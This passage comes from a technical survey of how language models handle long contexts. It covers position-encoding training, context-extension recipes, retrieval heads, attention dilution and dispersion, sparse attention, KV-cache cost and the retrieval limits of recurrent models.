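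| Test | Model | Standard RoPE | STRING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four needles, full window | Average of seven models | 67.8 | 85.7 |
| Four needles, 128K | Llama 3.1 8B | 66.0 | 95.2 |
| RULER, 128K | Llama 3.1 8B | 77.0 | 80.0 |
| RULER, 128K | Llama 3.1 70B | 66.6 | 81.7 |
| RULER, 128K | Qwen2 72B | 53.7 | 84.6 |

By RULER's threshold, the effective context length of the two largest models rose from 64K to 100K. This is a clear case of elicitation because the weights stayed the same. The models must already have been able to match a question with distant text, but poorly trained distances had kept them from using this ability.

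It is less clear when the models acquired the ability. Llama 3.1 may have learned a great deal about distant text during its very long context extension. The 1.3-billion-parameter model with the 2K window is more informative because it had only been pretrained. Its four-needle score rose from 56.6 to 84.6, so pretraining alone can give a model usable ability that it does not fully use, at least over short distances.

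The gains were also uneven. On InfiniteBench, a set of nine tasks at about 128K tokens, Llama 3.1 70B's average score rose from 45.3 to 56.9. About 70 percent of that gain came from one task, looking up values in a long list, where the score rose from 2 to 76. The score for answering questions about long texts rose only from 13.7 to 16.7. STRING improves how well a model uses its existing window but does not lengthen it.

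*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) lists undertrained positions among the reasons that long contexts are bound to be less useful than their size suggests. STRING is evidence that this particular cause isn't fundamental, because it largely repairs the defect with a small change to the position numbers and no training.

### How much later training is needed

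*Data Engineering for Scaling Language Models to 128K Context* (Fu, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argued that a model mostly acquires long-context ability during ordinary pretraining. In early 2024, researchers disagreed about whether a model had to learn this ability from hundreds of billions of extra tokens. Fu, Panda and colleagues took Llama 2 7B, which was pretrained at 4K, raised its RoPE base and continued training it on sequences of 80K. After 500 million tokens, the model could retrieve a sentence planted at most positions within 80K. After 5 billion, it could also do this at lengths between 80K and 128K, which it had not seen in training. At 10 billion, its performance at those unseen lengths began to weaken.

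Nothing in the new data specifically trained retrieval, so the authors concluded that the model could already do it. An and colleagues' result supports this conclusion. Each token can supply at most one example of a given distance, so 500 million tokens contain at most 500 million examples of it. The small models needed 100 billion examples at distance 1,280, at least 200 times as many. The comparison is rough, because Llama 2 is larger and finding one needle is easier than finding two of four. Still, the model must have carried over much of what it had learned at short distances.

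Fu and colleagues kept each source's share of the corpus constant but raised the proportion of long sequences within each source from about 30 to 70 percent. Without this change, the model predicted text almost as well but was much worse at retrieval. The 5-billion-token training run took about five days on eight A100 GPUs.

However, a model can pass a needle test and still do badly at comparing many passages. In *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2024) applied the same recipe, which trains on a few billion tokens, to Llama 3 8B. The resulting model got a perfect needle score, as did Llama 3.1 8B, but it scored only 23.1 at ranking documents by relevance, compared with 37.0 for Llama 3.1.

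Gao and colleagues' model, ProLong, started from Llama 3 8B, which has an 8K window, and trained on 20 billion tokens at 64K and another 20 billion at 512K. They raised the base from 500,000 to 8 million and then to 128 million. Both values exceed Men and colleagues' minimum for the corresponding length. On HELMET, which tests long-context tasks including retrieval, ranking, summarisation and learning from examples, ProLong averaged 49.4 at 128K. Llama 3.1 8B scored 46.5 after long-context training on 800 billion tokens, 20 times as many as ProLong.

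One of their experiments bears directly on position frequency. After the first 20 billion tokens, they continued training for 4 billion more at either 64K or 512K and tested both versions at 64K. The version trained at 512K did better on all four kinds of task, scoring 98.5 against 95.0 on recall and 32.9 against 28.0 on ranking. Only about 6 percent of tokens in a full 64K sequence have a token 60K positions before them, compared with 88 percent in a full 512K sequence. Training well beyond the length an agent will use may therefore be worthwhile.

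Gao and colleagues also tested ProLong on NoCha, which presents pairs of contradictory claims about recent novels. A model must judge both claims correctly, so random guessing scores 25 percent. ProLong scored 28.4 percent on books under 75,000 tokens and between 13 and 20 percent on longer ones, while GPT-4o scored 55.6 percent on the shorter books. After the extension, the 8-billion-parameter model could process whole books but still reasoned poorly about them. The gap to GPT-4o on the shorter books suggests that much of this weakness has causes other than position encoding.

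### Recipes in recent open models

Developers now use far more tokens to extend context windows than Fu and colleagues did. *Instella* (2025), a 3-billion-parameter model, used 20 billion tokens at 64K and 20 billion at 256K to support a 128K window. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives budgets of 50 billion tokens for its 7-billion-parameter model and 100 billion for its 32-billion-parameter model.

| Model | Length before | Longest training length | Extension tokens |
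|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, extended by Fu and colleagues | 4K | 80K | 5 billion |
| ProLong 8B | 8K | 512K | 40 billion |
| Instella 3B | 4K | 256K | 40 billion |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8K | 64K | 50 billion |
| Olmo 3 32B | 8K | 64K | 100 billion |
| Mellum2 | 8K | 128K | 117 billion |
| K2-Horizon | 8K | 512K | 1.9 trillion |

These totals are not estimates of the minimum, since Mellum2's RULER scores levelled off early, and they vary far too much for length alone to explain. They also include short data. Only 34 percent of Olmo 3's mix is long-context data, or 17 billion tokens for the smaller model. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends its window from 32K to 262K in four phases, and most tokens in each phase come from the general mixture used at the end of pretraining. The rest come from long documents and synthetic tasks, some of which insert questions into a long text.

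Developers include short documents in the training data because extending the context can damage other skills. Gao and colleagues found that training only on long documents lowered scores on short tasks and, after instruction tuning, even on long ones. They settled on 60 percent long data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate stage of about 20 billion tokens after the extension to 64K, meant to recover mathematics, coding and reasoning ability that the extension could weaken.

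Most of these recipes rescale RoPE, but not always in every layer. Some layers in Olmo 3 and Mellum2 attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, so a longer context adds no new token distances in those layers. Both teams applied YaRN only to the full-attention layers. In the *Mellum2 Technical Report*, this worked better than raising the RoPE base in all layers or leaving it unchanged.

### When longer pretraining sequences hurt

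If long distances are too rare in pretraining, one solution is to use long sequences from the start. The main objection is cost, but there may be another. In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models of 20, 55, 259 and 750 million parameters with context windows from 512 to 32K tokens. They trained every model on 10 billion tokens of long books from Project Gutenberg, so models of the same size differed only in window length.

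Accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions and on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, was highest with a window of about 2,048 tokens. Next-token prediction was best at about 8,192 tokens. Windows longer than these made results worse at all four model sizes. Replacing RoPE with another position encoding gave the same pattern, so RoPE's rotation angles don't seem to be the cause.

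The paper's explanation is that a model can lower its training error either by storing information in its weights or by looking it up in the context. If a character's occupation appears 5,000 tokens earlier in a novel, a model with a long window can copy it, so training puts less pressure on it to store knowledge in its weights. Consistent with this, as the window grew, the training signal shifted towards attention and away from the feed-forward layers, where models seem to store much of their factual knowledge.

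In a separate experiment, Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on questions accompanied by eight documents, of which none, four or all came from the question's subject area. Models trained with a larger share of relevant documents did better when the test included helpful documents, but they did worse without documents and were misled more by misleading ones. Training only the feed-forward layers helped the models cope without documents, while training only attention made them rely on documents more. This is good evidence that useful context can discourage memorisation in fine-tuning, but less direct evidence that the same mechanism caused the decline in pretraining.

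The pretraining result may not carry over to large models. The largest model tested had 750 million parameters, and the training data was 2.5 billion tokens of books repeated four times, whereas developers of current models use more than ten trillion varied tokens. Each training step also contained fewer separate passages when the window was longer, about 32 at 32K tokens compared with 2,048 at 512, and this might itself have harmed learning.

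The tests were short, and the best pretraining window depended on their length. In the language-modelling tests, a 512-token window worked best for examples averaging 28 tokens, a 2,048-token window for those averaging 88, and an 8,192-token window for those averaging 504. No test used a long text, so the results apply only to short tasks. They suggest that developers lose little by pretraining at 4K or 8K and lengthening the window later, as most already do to save computation.

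### What context extension doesn't undo

Some decisions made before pretraining are harder to reverse. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) pretrained 26 models of about 7 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens, then extended the context of each by training on the same 10 billion tokens at 64K. The models differed in four design choices, all found in the Llama, Qwen or Olmo families. Their HELMET scores at 32K still ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

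Pretraining at 4K instead of 8K lowered the score by only one to two points. Normalising the queries and keys, which makes training more stable, had a larger effect. Removing this step from Olmo 3's design and moving another normalisation step raised the score by six points. The other two choices, sharing keys and values among several queries and limiting some layers to a sliding window, save memory. Adding sliding windows lowered the score by 1.1 points in a model without shared keys and values, but by nine points on average in models with them.

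Longer extension did not close the gap. The researchers repeated the extension for three of the designs, using 1 billion and 50 billion tokens. After 50 billion, the worst design still performed below where the Llama 3 design had been after 1 billion. It could still catch up after hundreds of billions of tokens, and the models had far less pretraining than commercial ones. But the difference persisted in two designs that Bertsch and colleagues pretrained for longer.

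Pretraining on short sequences does not by itself fix the usable length. Developers have repeatedly extended it by 8 to 64 times with a small fraction of the original training, and starting at 4K instead of 8K causes only a slight loss. The evidence for an architectural limit is stronger, but it comes from particular combinations of design choices, not from attention in general. For a given architecture, the limits are best described as fixed only in the weak sense that context extension usually determines the window, and often much of the effective length, before RL begins. Even then, STRING shows that a finished model may be able to use more of its window than ordinary tests suggest.

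## How attention finds earlier text, and why length makes it harder

Even if the position encoding works at every distance in the window, the model still has to pick out the right passage from everything else in its context. It does this with attention heads. A head is one of several attention operations that each transformer layer runs in parallel, each with its own queries.

### How a head copies earlier text

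Suppose an agent's history contains the line "The secret passphrase is K7Q2X", then 50,000 tokens of other text, then a question asking for the passphrase. When the model starts its answer, a head scores every earlier token's key against the latest token's query. The softmax function turns these scores, s, into weights:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

Because of the exponential, a token whose score is 1 higher than another's gets 2.7 times its weight, and a token whose score is 10 higher gets about 22,000 times. If the passphrase's first token, say "K7", gets nearly all the weight, the head's output is almost equal to that token's value, and later layers turn it into a high probability that "K7" comes next. Once "K7" is in the answer, the next query matches the token after it in the passphrase, and the model continues copying in this way.

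The key for "K7" can match a question about passphrases only if it encodes the words before "K7". Earlier layers have to copy that information from the neighbouring tokens, so retrieval takes at least two steps.

### Retrieval heads

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the heads that do this copying. They ran about 600 needle tests on each model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and ten positions. Whenever the model produced a token from the needle, they checked which heads gave their largest weight to that same token in the text. A head's retrieval score is the average share of the needle it copied this way.

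Only 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. When the researchers disabled the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5 percent of the total, every model's needle score fell below 50 out of 100. Disabling 50 random heads did much less damage. Without its retrieval heads, a model still wrote fluently but made up the answer. It also did worse on problems it solved by writing out its reasoning, probably because it had to look back at the question and its earlier steps.

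The same attention heads retrieved earlier text before and after later training. Retrieval scores in a base model and its descendants correlated above 0.8, compared with less than 0.1 between model families. The descendants included a Llama 2 model extended from 4K to 80K and chat models trained on demonstrations and human feedback. This result applies to literal copying, and *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the test can miss heads that retrieve by meaning.

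*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) confirmed the effect of disabling retrieval heads and connected it to position encoding. Disabling 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B cut needle accuracy from 100 percent to zero, while disabling 87 other heads changed nothing. Disabling retrieval heads in Qwen2.5 7B lowered accuracy only to 58 percent. Bayram then zeroed the 32 slowest-rotating of the 128 numbers in each of OLMo's 30 strongest retrieval heads, and accuracy dropped to 17.5 percent. Zeroing 32 random numbers instead left accuracy at 98 percent. This fits Men and colleagues' argument that long-distance matching depends on the slow-rotating pairs.

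### When retrieval heads form

Bayram counted retrieval heads in 45 checkpoints from OLMo 2's pretraining. The count stayed at about 100 until the model had been trained on two trillion tokens, then rose rapidly to between 300 and 449. The size of the jump is uncertain because the checkpoints come from a single training run, and elsewhere in the same paper Bayram counted only 87 retrieval heads in OLMo 2 7B.

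Context extension mostly strengthens retrieval heads that already exist. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tracked Tencent's 80-billion-parameter Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of training that extended its context from 32K to 64K. Of the 30 strongest retrieval heads, 24 were still in the top 30 after the first 20 billion tokens, and 28 or 29 of the top 30 carried over between consecutive checkpoints after that. Because the model had already trained at 32K, we can infer little from this about pretraining on short text.

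Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) ran a cleaner test in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*. They pretrained models with 0.6 billion parameters at a context length of 4K tokens, then extended it to 256K by training on 8 billion tokens. The version with the widest attention heads had an average of 5.0 retrieval heads before extension and 6.3 after, including all the original ones. The researchers then repeated the extension with the matrices that produce queries, keys and values frozen. The average RULER score still rose by 7.4 points, and unfreezing the matrices added only 2.3. Most of the improvement therefore came from other parts of the model adapting to the attention it already had.

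Frozen extension brought no gain with the narrowest heads. Developers choose head width before pretraining, and it can matter a great deal. Of two models with 3 billion parameters and the same cache size, one with a few heads of 512 numbers each averaged 50.9 on RULER after extension, while the other, with four times as many heads of 128 numbers each, averaged 35.9. Each score comes from a single run, and smaller models' scores varied widely between runs, but the widest heads also scored highest on average in those models.

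Retrieval heads don't account for everything a model learns during context extension. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), the number of heads rose from 10 to 13 or 14 early on and then levelled off, while performance kept improving.

### What fine-tuning and RL change

Training on short text can strengthen retrieval over long text. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer ordinary chat prompts twice, once normally and once with its retrieval heads disabled, and trained it to prefer the normal answers. The prompts averaged 64 tokens and the answers 495. The model's HELMET score at 128K rose from 46.4 to 48.7. Disabling random heads instead gave 47.0, so part of the gain came from preference training in general. Retrieval scores rose by an average of 0.051 for the targeted heads and 0.001 for the others. Qwen3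 8B gained less than a point at 128K, and disabling random heads worked slightly better for that model at that length.

The evidence on RL is less direct. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied whether a model follows a document that contradicts what it has memorised. They disabled each of Qwen2.5 1.5B's 336 attention heads in turn to find the eight that mattered most, then repeated the search after training. At least seven of the eight were the same, whether the training used demonstrations, preferences or RL. But RL barely changed the model's behaviour, so there was little change that new heads could have caused. The inputs were also short, and the starting model had already been instruction-tuned.

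RL can still change what the heads attend to. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) found that after RL, Qwen3 4B attended less to the task description and more to the latest observation in all three agent environments studied. An agent trained this way could lose track of its goal on a long task even though the goal is still in its context.

### Attention dilution

Longer text makes retrieval harder even when every head works as intended. Suppose the right token's score exceeds those of the n − 1 other tokens, which all score the same, by d. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by the others' exponential gives the right token's weight:

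w = exp(d) / (exp(d) + n − 1)

Each irrelevant token takes only a tiny share, but the shares add up. To keep a given weight w, the lead has to be

d = ln(n − 1) + ln(w / (1 − w))

| Tokens in context | Weight with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 9.1 |
| 10,000 | 0.69 | 11.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.18 | 13.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 16.0 |

If an attention head scores the relevant token 10 higher than every other token, it copies that token's value almost perfectly from a context of 1,000 tokens, but at a million tokens it returns mostly an average of irrelevant values. To keep copying accurately, the head needs a lead that grows with the logarithm of the context length, by about 0.7 for each doubling.

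### The dispersion theorem

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) that a model with fixed weights cannot keep its attention sharp as the context grows without limit. The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary, layers that are continuous functions, and softmax attention over the whole context at a temperature above zero. The temperature divides the scores before softmax, so a lower temperature makes attention sharper. Under these assumptions, for any small positive number ε, there is a context length at which every token's attention weight falls below ε.

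The proof shows that scores stay between a fixed minimum and maximum, however long the text is, because the vectors used to compute them stay within a bounded region. A finite vocabulary gives a finite set of input vectors, and continuous layers and weighted averages keep the resulting vectors bounded. If the minimum and maximum scores are δ apart and the temperature is 1, no token's weight among n tokens can exceed exp(δ)/n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

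How soon this matters depends on the spread, δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, the average δ across Gemma 7B's heads was 5.8, and the largest was 32.7. At that length, a head with a spread of 5.8 can give a single token at most about 8 percent of its weight. A head with a spread of 32.7 could in principle keep 90 percent on one token among more than ten trillion. This best case assumes that every other token has the lowest possible score, but it shows that the theorem alone doesn't rule out sharp attention at a million tokens.

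A model may learn to score the relevant text only as far above the rest as its training length requires. Veličković and colleagues trained a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Accuracy was 98.6 percent at 16 items, 53.8 percent at 1,024 and 12.4 percent at 16,384.

### Keeping attention sharp

One remedy is to make the temperature depend on length. Scalable-Softmax, as *TabICLv2* (2026) describes it, multiplies the scores by s ln n, where each head learns its own s. A lead of d then becomes s·d·ln n, and the weight becomes

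w = n^(sd) / (n^(sd) + n − 1)

If sd is 1.2, the weight rises from 0.80 at 1,000 tokens to 0.94 at a million. The theorem doesn't apply here because the scores no longer have a fixed maximum.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, showed in a simplified model that the scaling factor should grow on the order of ln n. Weaker scaling makes the tokens' representations nearly identical, and stronger scaling stops the tokens from exchanging information. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, found that the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the best one, and can range from the square root of ln n to (ln n)². In needle tests on a hybrid model, *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) found that a factor that grew with length worked better than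 a constant one, which worked better than none.

Veličković and colleagues suggest changing attention, for example by selecting a single token, attending only to nearby text, discarding irrelevant tokens first, or using weights that don't have to sum to one. These designs avoid the theorem's assumptions but have other problems. Attention that selects a single token is hard to train, and weights without a fixed sum make it harder to rank tokens.

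A standard transformer can also narrow the search over several layers. One layer might mark the sentences that mention a passphrase, and a later head can match on that mark together with other clues from the question. If two clues each add 8 to the score, a token that matches both scores 16 higher than unrelated text, enough to give it a weight of 0.9 at a million tokens. Dispersion still occurs at longer lengths, because the theorem also covers models with many layers.

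Ordinary training on longer text can also reduce the effect. Liang and colleagues kept the needle 16,000 tokens before the question and added increasing amounts of text in front of it, so the distance stayed the same while more text competed for attention. Adding text made the model less certain of the right answer before it was trained on longer text, but made little difference afterward.

### Distractors

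The dilution formula treats all the other tokens as equally irrelevant, but a few near matches can lower the right token's weight more than a million unrelated tokens can. If four near matches each score just 1 below the right token, that token's weight is only 1 / (1 + 4 exp(−1)), or about 0.40, even with no other text. Longer histories usually contain more near matches, which may help explain why Chroma found that distractors did more damage in longer inputs.

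Sharper attention helps only if the right token already scores highest. Doubling all the scores in this example raises that token's weight to 0.65, but if a distractor scored highest, doubling would increase the distractor's weight instead. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of error in models with all their heads working, when retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong passage. To avoid it, the model has to encode what distinguishes the two passages, such as which version of a file is the latest. The softmax formula doesn't prevent the model from learning this.

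### Position bias

How well a model uses a passage may also depend on where the passage is. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Liu and colleagues varied the position of the relevant document among many others. GPT-3.5 and Claude answered best when it was near the beginning or the end, an effect known as "lost in the middle".

Chowdhury traces the effect to the architecture. A language model's causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and an untrained model spreads its attention about evenly over them. With three tokens and two layers, the first token can influence the last one directly or through the second, while the second can influence it only directly. The first token has a 0.61 share of the influence on the last token's output, the second has 0.28, and the last token itself has 0.11.

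Transformers also have residual connections, which carry each token's vector past the attention step and add it to that step's output. If half of each layer's output comes from this shortcut, the shares of influence become 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44, so the middle token now has the least. This pattern exists before any training.

Chowdhury measured the same U shape in an untrained 24-layer Qwen2 model, with and without RoPE, and found that it persisted after pretraining. However, the measurement shows how strongly a small change at each position affects the output, not how accurately the model answers questions. Chowdhury doesn't claim that training cannot overcome the bias.

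Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) put more emphasis on what the training data require in *Lost in the Middle*. They trained GPT-2 and Llama models from scratch on lists of 64 nouns. Models that had to recall the whole list tended to start from the beginning, and models that had to recall only the last few items did best near the end. When trained on both tasks, GPT-2 models developed the U shape, while Llama 3.2 1B still recalled nearly everything but started from both ends.

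The two explanations overlap. Salvatore and colleagues trained T5, whose encoder reads in both directions, to recall whole lists, and it showed no preference for the beginning. That preference therefore seems to depend on one-directional processing. The explanations differ more over the preference for recent text, which Chowdhury attributes to residual connections and Salvatore and colleagues attribute to tasks that reward it.

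Results from full-sized models suggest that training can largely override the architectural bias. Extension made Hunyuan-A13B much more certain of answers in the middle of its input. *LongCrafter* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions with evidence spread through long documents, and both then retrieved almost perfectly at every position. With two other training sets, accuracy fell to about 71 percent on Llama and 40 percent on Qwen as the evidence moved later. An and colleagues found that earlier open models instead failed mostly on needles near the beginning. Similar architectures should not differ this much if the causal mask and residual connections determined the final result.

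### Why the best models still retrieve well

Under the dispersion theorem, attention must eventually spread out as the context grows, but the theorem doesn't specify at what length. It is therefore consistent with GPT-6 Astra's nearly perfect MRCR scores close to a million tokens. Going from 8,000 to a million tokens raises the lead that the relevant token needs in attention score by only 4.8. A model can gain that much through larger query and key vectors, a length-dependent temperature or better matching across layers. OpenAI has not said which of these Astra uses.

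The architecture makes the lead in attention score that relevant text needs over other text grow with length, and head width may affect how easily a model learns to produce that lead. Training determines most of the rest, including how large a lead the model produces, whether it can tell relevant text from distractors, and how much position matters.

Small error rates matter more when a task needs many lookups than when it needs only one. If each lookup succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, a chain of 100 succeeds 90 percent of the time, but if each succeeds 99 percent of the time, the chain succeeds only 37 percent of the time. Sharper attention doesn't solve aggregation. If a head averages over 5,000 customer messages to estimate the share of complaints, one more complaint changes the result by 0.0002, and the later layers have to detect that difference.

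## Memory cost, sparse attention and fixed-size state

Even a model that can find any passage in its context has to store that context and search it for every new token. The architecture determines how fast the required memory and time grow with context length, so a developer may have to limit an agent's context to save memory or time before accuracy becomes a problem.

### What a long context costs

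Take a standard transformer with 80 layers, each of which stores eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, the KV cache grows by

80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes per token

A history of 200,000 tokens takes up 66 GB, and one of a million tokens takes up 328 GB. An Nvidia H800 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a single agent's million-token cache would fill more than four chips, not counting the model itself. The model has to reread the whole cache to generate each new token. If the 64 query heads didn't share keys and values, the cache would be eight times as large.

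Computation grows faster than memory as the context gets longer. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026) report in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* that one layer of full attention needs about 2HdN² arithmetic operations to read N tokens, where H is the number of query heads and d is the size of each head. Their test model has 41 layers, each with 64 query heads of size 128, and uses about 6 billion parameters per token. At two operations per parameter, everything except attention takes roughly 12 billion operations per token. Attention overtakes this at about 18,000 tokens, and at a million tokens it takes about 56 times as many operations as everything else.

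RL multiplies both costs because the model has to attempt each task several times. GRPO, the method used for *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. If the 80-layer model ran a whole round of the K2 Team's search training at once, with 2,048 rollouts of about 58,000 tokens each, the caches would need 39 TB, or 671 TB with a million tokens per rollout. Developers can run fewer rollouts at a time, but then each round takes longer. They may therefore keep RL rollouts far shorter than the context window to save money, even if the model could learn more from longer ones.

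### How sparse attention selects tokens

Sparse attention saves computation by attending to only some of the earlier tokens. In DeepSeek-V3.2, a small component called the indexer first scores every earlier token s for the current token t:

I(t, s) = w₁ ReLU(q₁ · k) + w₂ ReLU(q₂ · k) + …

Here k is a short key for the earlier token, and the queries q and weights w come from the current token. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The main attention then applies softmax to the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens and ignores the rest. In a 128K-token context, that is 1.6 percent of the text.

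The indexer's compute still grows with the square of the context length, but each comparison takes little compute because it uses few heads and low-precision numbers. The main attention's compute grows only in proportion to the length. The cache doesn't shrink, because a later token may attend to any earlier token.

Selection also limits attention dilution. With 2,047 other selected tokens, a relevant token needs a score lead of 9.8 to get a weight of 0.9, however long the history is. With full attention over a million tokens, it needs a lead of 16.0. But if the indexer leaves the relevant token out, its weight in that layer is zero, no matter how well it would have matched in the main attention. Other layers and later tokens may still attend to it.

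*Multi-layer Indexer* (2026) gives an idea of how much poor selection hurts performance. It made DeepSeek-V3.2's selection progressively coarser, apparently by having more layers share one indexer's choices. At the coarsest setting, the score fell by 2.7 points on LongBench and by 29.8 on LongBench v2, which has harder questions and longer documents. With distillation, which trains a model to imitate another's outputs, the score on LongBench v2 fell by 5.2 points.

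### Converting a model after pretraining

DeepSeek added the indexer to a model it had already pretrained with full attention and extended to 128K. It first froze everything else and trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to predict how the existing heads distributed their attention. It then turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 943.7 billion tokens, about half as many as the K2 Team used for all its context extension.

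DeepSeek found that its sparse model did not perform substantially worse than the previous model, V3.1-Terminus, on short or long tasks. Users who compared answers on the website Chatbot Arena rated the two about equally. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse model scored four points higher. But it was also trained on 944 billion more tokens, which may explain the gain.

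Lai and colleagues at the Chinese developer MiniMax made a fairer comparison. They trained three versions of a 109-billion-parameter model on 3 trillion tokens each. One used full attention throughout, one used sparse attention almost from the start, and one switched from full to sparse attention after 2.6 trillion tokens. The sparse versions select 16 blocks of 128 tokens, again 2,048 tokens in total.

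| Test | Full attention | Sparse from the start | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 67.0 | 67.2 | 66.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 76.2 | 77.7 | 73.7 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 61.0 | 64.0 | 57.9 |
| RULER, 8K | 79.8 | 84.2 | 77.2 |
| RULER, 32K | 75.0 | 77.5 | 75.7 |

The converted model lost two to three points on several tests, while the model trained with sparse attention from the start often beat full attention. After another 140 billion tokens of long-context training, the converted model scored 72.1 on RULER at 128K, against 72.0 for full attention, and 45.9 on HELMET, against 46.5. It scored 2.1 points lower on ranking and retrieving documents, and Lai and colleagues say they still have to close the gap in long-context retrieval. Each design was trained only once, so differences this small may be due to chance.

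At a million tokens, the paper's design cuts attention's operations by a factor of 28.4. In practice, the model read its input 14.2 times as fast and generated text 7.6 times as fast. If the index keys also have 128 numbers, the paper's formula implies that nearly 90 percent of the remaining operations go into scoring tokens for selection. The operations for scoring still grow quadratically with context length, so sparse attention allows longer contexts before computation becomes a problem, but doesn't remove the problem.

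### Compressing the cache

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) also reduces memory. About half of its layers merge the stored entries of every four tokens into one. In the larger model, these layers select at most 1,024 merged entries to attend to. The other layers merge every 128 tokens into one entry and attend to all of the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. Each layer also keeps the latest 128 tokens unmerged.

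At a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27 percent of V3.2's computation per token and 10 percent of its cache. DeepSeek estimates that the V4 cache is about 2 percent of the size it would be if every layer stored eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers each for each token. For the 80-layer example, 2 percent would be less than 7 GB. The model has to merge tokens before it receives later questions, so it might lose details such as an exact file path.

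DeepSeek introduced sparse attention into V4 during pretraining instead of converting a finished model. The smaller version trained with full attention for the first trillion tokens. It switched to sparse attention when the sequences reached 64K tokens and kept using it for most of its 32 trillion training tokens, as the sequences grew to a million.

### Recurrent layers

A recurrent layer keeps no cache of individual tokens. It has a state of fixed size, which it updates after each token and uses in place of the earlier text. In linear attention, one common form, the state S is a square grid of numbers:

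new S = γS + vkᵀ

output = Sq

The product vkᵀ records the new token's value v under its key k, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes older records fade. Multiplying the state by a query q returns a mixture of the stored values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. With keys and values of 128 numbers, the state holds 16,384 numbers, as many as one attention head's cache holds after 64 tokens. At most 128 keys of that size can be perpendicular to one another, so beyond that the records must interfere. Some newer designs, such as Gated DeltaNet, erase what is stored under a key before writing the new value.

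A model with a state of S bits can't reproduce more than S bits of arbitrary text, however the layer writes to the state. The state can take at most 2^S values, and everything the model writes after the text ends depends on that value, so the model can reproduce at most 2^S different texts. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that for random text of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, the probability of an error is greater than 1 − 2^S / D^L. Its example is a state with 1,000 numbers of 32 bits each. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so this state can hold about 2,000 tokens. The same bound applies to a written summary of limited length.

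The bound alone is not very restrictive. A million random tokens contain about 15.6 million bits, or 2 MB, and ordinary text contains less because it is more predictable. The 80-layer transformer used 328 GB to store the same number of tokens. A large recurrent model could in principle have enough room, but it would have to learn to store the text so that it can recover any part on request.

### Copying and retrieval in practice

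Jelassi and colleagues tested this by training models of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of letters. On strings of up to 300 letters, transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba, a modern recurrent model. They then trained both on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero soon after the strings passed 50 letters, while the transformers' declined gradually. The transformers had learned to search the original string for the last few letters they had written and copy the letter that followed.

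The gap also appeared in pretrained models. Pythia transformers were much better than Mamba models of similar size at looking up numbers in a phone book given in the context, although Mamba was better at predicting ordinary text. These are small models from 2023, but the result shows that a model can be good at predicting the next token and still be poor at retrieval.

Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024) proved in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* that a recurrent model whose memory grows too slowly can't reliably look up a value in a list of pairs, even if it writes out its reasoning first. Its state may no longer contain the value by the time the reasoning starts. Such a model also can't reliably decide whether a list of links forms a tree, which requires comparing links from all over the input.

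Wen and colleagues also proved that a recurrent model can close the gap with either a single transformer layer at the end or a tool that searches the input for a pattern. With reasoning and either addition, the model can in principle solve every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. In their experiments with tiny models, reasoning alone helped Mamba less as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes, but with search it was almost always right. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

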